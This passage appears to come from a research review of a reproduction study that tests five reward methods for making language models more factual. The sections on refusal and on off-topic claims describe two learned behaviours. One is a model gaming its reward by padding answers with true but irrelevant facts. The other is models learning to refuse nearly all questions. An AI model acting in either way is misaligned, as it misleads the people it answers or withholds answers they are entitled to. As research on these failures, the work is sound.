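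The medical results are consistent with the advice from Wang and colleagues to add grounding and coverage instead of multiplying them, because the two studies add different things. Adding grounding to coverage lets a policy learn from an answer that is complete but contains one unsupported sentence, whereas adding up the items on a checklist lets a reminder to drink water make up for failing to send someone to hospital. The coverage formula shares this weakness because it gives every required point the same weight. The ferry traveller's closing date would count no more than any other required point, even if missing it leaves the traveller stranded.

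## Independent reproduction and the reliability of factuality scores

The teams that designed these rewards also measured most of the gains, each with its own model, questions and checker. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues reported an attempt to reproduce five methods for making models more factual. They first followed each original paper as closely as they could, then trained the same starting model separately with each method and gave every version the same tests. They could not fully reproduce any paper's results, and no method clearly improved on the starting model in the shared tests.

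### What the five methods reward

FLAME and FactAlign train offline, on answers that a fact checker has already scored. A surprising result with biographies motivated *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024). When a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model could consult retrieved documents, 55 per cent of the facts it wrote were correct, compared with 39 per cent without documents. But training the model to prefer the biographies written with documents lowered its score without them to 24 per cent. Those biographies probably contained facts that the model did not know, so it learned to make statements it could not support from memory.

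FLAME trains the model on its own answers. For questions that call for facts, the model first learns to imitate answers it wrote before any fine-tuning. DPO then trains it on pairs of answers that differ in their share of correct facts, and on pairs that differ in how well they follow instructions.

*FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) uses KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single answers labelled good or bad. An answer is labelled good if its F1@100 is above 0.75, so even an answer without errors needs more than 60 claims. Each sentence is also labelled, and is good only if all its claims have support.

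The other three methods train online. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. It also adds or subtracts a point depending on the format, and adds the share of facts in the model's reasoning that Wikipedia supports.

In *FAITH* (2026), Dong, Wu and colleagues ask the starting model each question six times, note whether any answer is right and whether the answers agree, and describe the result in the prompt. The reward is 1 point for a right answer, plus a bonus or penalty of 1 or 2 points that depends on this description. Because this bonus or penalty is the same for every answer to a question, it cancels out of the formula for the best policy and can't make one answer more likely than another.

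The fifth method is the three-part reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, which Amatya's team calls FactGRPO.

### Results in the original set-ups

Lin and colleagues reported that FLAME reduces errors without making answers less helpful. The table compares the published and reproduced results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The win rate is how often a GPT-4 judge preferred a model's answers to those of the standard model, which was trained with ordinary imitation and DPO.

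| Training | Correct facts in biographies, published | Reproduced | Win rate, published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation | 44.7% | 53.9% | 27.1% | 26.1% |
| Ordinary imitation and DPO | 42.3% | 51.6% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| FLAME's imitation stage | 49.5% | 54.6% | 29.1% | 19.3% |
| FLAME, both stages | 47.9% | 54.2% | 51.2% | 37.7% |

The reproduction found a factual gain over the standard model of 2.6 points, about half the published 5.6. It did not support the claim about helpfulness. After the imitation stage, the reproduced model was already less helpful than a model trained by ordinary imitation, whereas the original had been slightly more helpful.

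Differences in the set-up may explain some of this. The original imitation data included examples of judging answers, but Amatya's team left these examples out of FLAME's version. The team also had to replace FLAME's unreleased reward models and a retired version of the GPT-4 judge. With only one training run, the team could not tell which change mattered.

FactAlign did better when the team tested the model that Huang and Chen had released. Its precision was 5.5 points higher than that of the Llama 3 model it started from, close to the published gain of 6.6. Its F1@100 rose by only 2.7 points, compared with 7.3 in the original, partly because the answers in this test contained about 46 claims each, rather than 120 or more.

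Retraining a small Gemma model with FactAlign lowered F1@100 by 2.6 points, whereas the published result was a gain of 24.8 points. The team that retrained the model had left out the general preference data that FactAlign mixes in. Huang and Chen had already found that without these data the model repeats itself and ends up no better than before training. The failed retraining therefore supports their finding that factual labels alone are not enough.

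### Fewer errors through refusal

The published results for KnowRL already suggest that the model mostly learned to refuse. Ren and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 300 SimpleQA questions. The counts below follow from their percentages.

| Reward | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 5 | 234 | 61 |
| Format and final answer | 6 | 182 | 112 |
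| Full KnowRL reward | 5 | 173 | 122 |
| Full reward, but −1 for refusing | 3 | 236 | 61 |

Checking the facts in the reasoning removed only nine more wrong answers than the simpler reward did. The improvement disappeared when a refusal lost a point instead of earning one.

In the reproduction, the released model refused 93 per cent of 500 SimpleQA questions, up from 10 per cent, and gave two right answers, down from nine. Its accuracy on attempted questions still rose from 2.0 to 5.7 per cent, because it attempted only 35 questions instead of 449. The published figure also rose, from 1.9 to 4.6 per cent.

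Amatya's team also trained its own KnowRL models. The model ended up refusing almost everything in every run that used the released code's learning rate, which is ten times the paper's, and in the runs that skipped the initial imitation stage. In a run with that stage and the paper's learning rate, the model refused only 0.2 per cent of questions.

The model in that run had not learned the behaviour that gives the most reward, although the run looks healthier. Refusing gives a higher expected reward than answering unless the chance of being right is above two-thirds. The run's average reward was about −0.64, while refusing every question would have given at least 0. A better optimiser or longer training might well have made this model refuse too.

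In the reproduction, the model trained with FAITH did not learn to refuse questions. FAITH's classifier marked between 17 and 56 per cent of the questions in each dataset as unknown to the model, but the model answered almost all of them. This is understandable, because the imitation stage uses the correct answer as the target even for unknown questions. Reinforcement learning raised precision by an average of 0.33 points over four datasets, compared with 1.20 in the paper.

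The FactGRPO run was too short to test the published result, with 400 steps instead of about 3,700. Precision rose from 35.8 to 36.9 per cent on biographies and from 61.9 to 64.7 per cent on Alpaca-Fact, a set of fact-seeking instructions. The published gains were about 20 points on each. The number of supported claims fell slightly in the reproduction, whereas it had risen in the original.

### One model, one set of tests

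For the shared comparison, Amatya and colleagues started every method from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, and left the model's own weights unchanged. They used GPT-4o to grade short answers and VeriScore to check the claims in long ones.

| Model | SimpleQA: right | Wrong | Declined | TruthfulQA: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34 | 154 | 812 | 41.6% |
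| FLAME | 32 | 117 | 851 | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 32 | 155 | 813 | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 32 | 146 | 822 | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 52 | 534 | 414 | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 49 | 951 | 0 | 17.0% |

On 1,000 SimpleQA questions, FactGRPO gave 18 more correct answers but also 380 more wrong ones. An accuracy score that counts wrong answers and refusals the same would show this as an improvement.

FLAME gave 37 fewer wrong answers and only two fewer right ones, a modest improvement that the same kind of score hides. The choice of questions alone is unlikely to explain that large a drop in wrong answers, but a single training run can't show whether the method would produce it again.

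For the long answers, the team used a language model to label each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the prompt. The last two columns show F1@K after removing irrelevant claims, where K is 20 for biographies and 19 for Alpaca-Fact.

| Model | Supported claims per biography | Biography precision | Biography F1, relevant claims | Alpaca-Fact F1, relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.0 | 35.1% | 0.325 | 0.500 |
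| FLAME | 10.6 | 33.8% | 0.324 | 0.492 |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 34.3% | 0.326 | 0.478 |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 28.1% | 0.291 | 0.500 |
| FactGRPO | 10.1 | 34.2% | 0.342 | 0.489 |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 37.4% | 0.036 | 0.012 |

Two improvements over the starting model were statistically significant. With irrelevant claims removed, FAITH's biography precision was 37.2 per cent, compared with 28.3 per cent for the starting model. But FAITH's biographies averaged three words, so they made almost no claims that could be wrong.

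The other improvement was FactGRPO's tiny gain of 0.017 in biography F1. This gain did not appear on Alpaca-Fact, and it was no longer significant when the team raised K from 20 to 23.

### Rewarding true claims about the wrong subject

When asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, the model trained with FactGRPO replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, it described the Shaolin Temple in China. These answers scored 0.93 and 0.84 on the precision term.

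The reward favours such answers because it gives no points for admitting ignorance. An answer that stops after "I don't know" contains no claims, so it scores 0 for precision and can earn at most 0.1 for relevance. If the model adds 13 true statements about gardening, the precision term rises to 13/14, or 0.93, even though none of them concerns the man in the question.

These two answers come from a first run in which the team left out the relevance term. Restoring it hardly changed the results. The judge preferred the new answer about a third of the time, so the term added only 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3.

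Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking, and their examples clearly show that off-topic facts can earn a high reward. They provide less evidence that training made the problem worse. About 36 per cent of FactGRPO's biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims, which is at the low end of the range for methods that write long answers. Its biographies averaged 1.1 such claims, compared with 1.4 for the starting model. On Alpaca-Fact, the average rose slightly, from 4.0 to 4.4. The original experiments by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used much longer training and provide better evidence that a policy learns to add filler.

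KnowRL and FAITH fail on long answers because their rewards were designed for short questions. KnowRL's format check looks for tags that the model never produced in these tests. Its fact check looks up Wikipedia pages by title, but an open question has no such title. That left only the verdict on the whole answer to guide training, and KnowRL's answers became longer and less precise.

FAITH counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer or the reference answer contains it. If the reference answer to the ferry question were "31 October", "October" would pass. This rule accepts incomplete answers, but the imitation stage probably did more to shorten the model's answers. That stage trained the model on brief answers from question-answering datasets, which cut the average biography from 274 words to three before reinforcement learning began.

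The team also applied each reward to every model's answers. FLAME's reward gave the starting model's answers higher scores than FLAME's own. FactGRPO's answers scored highest under FactGRPO's reward, but mainly because all the others failed its format check. Several of these comparisons divide the reward by answer length, which the original training did not do, so they are better evidence of the rewards' biases than of whether training succeeded.

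### Why online and offline training came out alike

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found online training better than DPO, particularly for usefulness. In the shared comparison, however, the choice between online and offline methods seemed to matter little, and neither was clearly better than the starting model.

Most of the changes had already happened in the imitation stage. After that stage alone, FactGRPO answered 23.6 per cent of TruthfulQA questions correctly and FAITH 16.5 per cent, almost the same as after the full training. FactGRPO's reinforcement learning turned 38 wrong TruthfulQA answers into right ones and 42 right answers into wrong ones. For every method with a separate imitation stage, the later stage changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 percentage points, and precision and F1 on long answers by less than three points. None of these differences was significant.

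The imitation stage also explains most of FactGRPO's errors on SimpleQA. The starting model declined 81 per cent of the questions, but only 42 per cent after imitation. Selecting the imitation data for factual precision probably taught the model to answer when it should have declined, because a refusal that makes no claims has no precision to measure.

The comparison provides weak evidence about online versus offline training, because a method that samples new answers has little chance to show an advantage if the training barely changes the model.

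### How measurement choices change the scores

Changes to the measurement often moved scores more than training did. The table shows effects on models whose weights stayed the same.

| Change in measurement | Effect |
|---|---|
| Removing irrelevant claims from long answers | Precision falls by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact |
| Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web | Precision of long answers falls by about 20 points |
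| Raising K from 5 to 29 | The starting model's biography F1 falls from 0.442 to 0.331 |
| Replacing GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b as the grader | Up to a third of TruthfulQA labels change |
| Leaving out answers that make no claims | FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact rises from 10.1 to 78.1% |
| Using a version of LongFact regenerated in 2026 | FactAlign scores shift by about 19 points |

Some of these changes affect some models more than others, which can change their ranking. FactGRPO's biography precision was slightly below the starting model's when the evidence came from web search, but significantly above it when the evidence came from the person's Wikipedia article. The articles supported only about two-fifths of the claims that web search supported, so many claims that look true when checked against web search look false when checked against Wikipedia.

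The usual way of choosing K also makes a model's score depend on which other models are included. Adding several versions of FAITH, which give very short answers, lowers the median used to set K and raises the F1 of every model that gives long answers. The team avoided this by fixing K for its main comparison.

The choice of grader affected individual labels more than averages. With gpt-oss-120b as the grader, the starting model's score on TruthfulQA rose from 41.6 to 46.6 per cent, and FactGRPO and FAITH still scored far below the starting model. Many more labels changed than a five-point rise requires, so changes in opposite directions must have largely cancelled out.

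The claim extractor is unreliable too. When the team ran it twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. It extracted song titles from a biography of the singer Mindy Smith and counted them as supported claims. In another biography, it twice counted the statement that a woman was a community leader, the second time with a grammatical mistake.

The method of choosing a model's tokens can change its error rate about as much as training does. When Ren and colleagues tested their starting model by always taking the most probable token, it answered 78.0 per cent of SimpleQA questions wrongly. When they allowed some randomness and averaged over five answers per question, it answered 62.5 per cent wrongly. KnowRL training lowered the error rate by 20.3 points in the first test and 14.2 points in the second.

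### Three hundred claims checked by hand

To see how often VeriScore was wrong, two members of Amatya's team independently checked 300 claims, 50 from each of the six models. They saw each claim with its surrounding sentences and up to ten web search results, but not VeriScore's verdict. A claim counted as supported only if the evidence stated or clearly implied every part of it.

The annotators often disagreed about whether a claim was supported. They gave the same verdict on 78 per cent of claims, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.50. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement. VeriScore matched their verdict on 84 per cent of the claims they agreed on.

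VeriScore's mistakes were mostly rejections of claims that the search results supported. Among claims on which the annotators agreed, they confirmed 97 per cent of its acceptances but only 65 per cent of its rejections. The agreement rates imply that the 65 per cent figure is based on about 80 claims, so its margin of error is around 10 points either way.

Precision scores based on VeriScore are therefore probably too low. The starting model's biographies averaged 12.0 accepted and 15.6 rejected claims, so VeriScore accepted 43 per cent. If the audit's rates applied to all these claims, about 62 per cent would have support. This correction is rough because the team balanced the sample between accepted and rejected claims and between relevant and irrelevant ones, and because the rates exclude claims on which the annotators disagreed.

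False rejections matter even more when VeriScore is used as a reward, because they can make a general remark about gardening less likely to be penalised than a specific fact about a little-known garden designer.

The relevance labels had a similar weakness. The annotators confirmed the label for 99 per cent of the claims marked relevant but only 55 per cent of those marked irrelevant. Removing the claims labelled irrelevant therefore lowers precision too much. If only 55 per cent of the removed claims were irrelevant, the proper reduction would be roughly 2 to 8 points instead of 4 to 15. The share of biographies with irrelevant claims is probably overestimated as well.

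### How much the null result rules out

The strongest findings concern the models that the original teams trained and released, because too little training in the reproduction can't explain them. KnowRL's released model refused 93 per cent of questions, and FactAlign's kept most of its gain in precision.

The shared comparison is weaker evidence against the methods. Each method had only one training run, and training only adapters may have limited what the model could learn. FactGRPO ran for about a tenth of its published training steps. FAITH's reinforcement learning covered about a fifth of the data used in the original set-up, and FAITH's final stage, which corrects answers using retrieved documents, was missing.

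FLAME had a more basic problem in the shared comparison. Its factual imitation data came from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, not the 8-billion-parameter model the team was training. Llama 2's answers may have included facts the smaller model did not know, a problem FLAME was designed to avoid.

Amatya and colleagues asked all five original teams about differences between their papers and the released materials. Only the FAITH team had replied by the time Amatya and colleagues wrote their paper. It supplied the training data for the missing final stage and confirmed that it had lost the configuration for Llama 3. The FLAME team never released its code, and the released code for KnowRL contained an error that removed more than half of the facts its reward was supposed to check.

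The study did not test TRM, the binary reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues, or rewards based on rubrics. The rerun of FactGRPO's reward in *Only Say What You Know* gave more favourable results for one of its four models, Llama-3.1-8B, which improved on all five tests by between 4 and 10 points of F1. The model's biography score rose from 48.2 to 55.0 per cent, whereas in Amatya's shared comparison it rose only from 37.0 to 38.3 before irrelevant claims were removed. *Only Say What You Know* had trained the model to reason before applying the reward, so the two experiments had different starting points.
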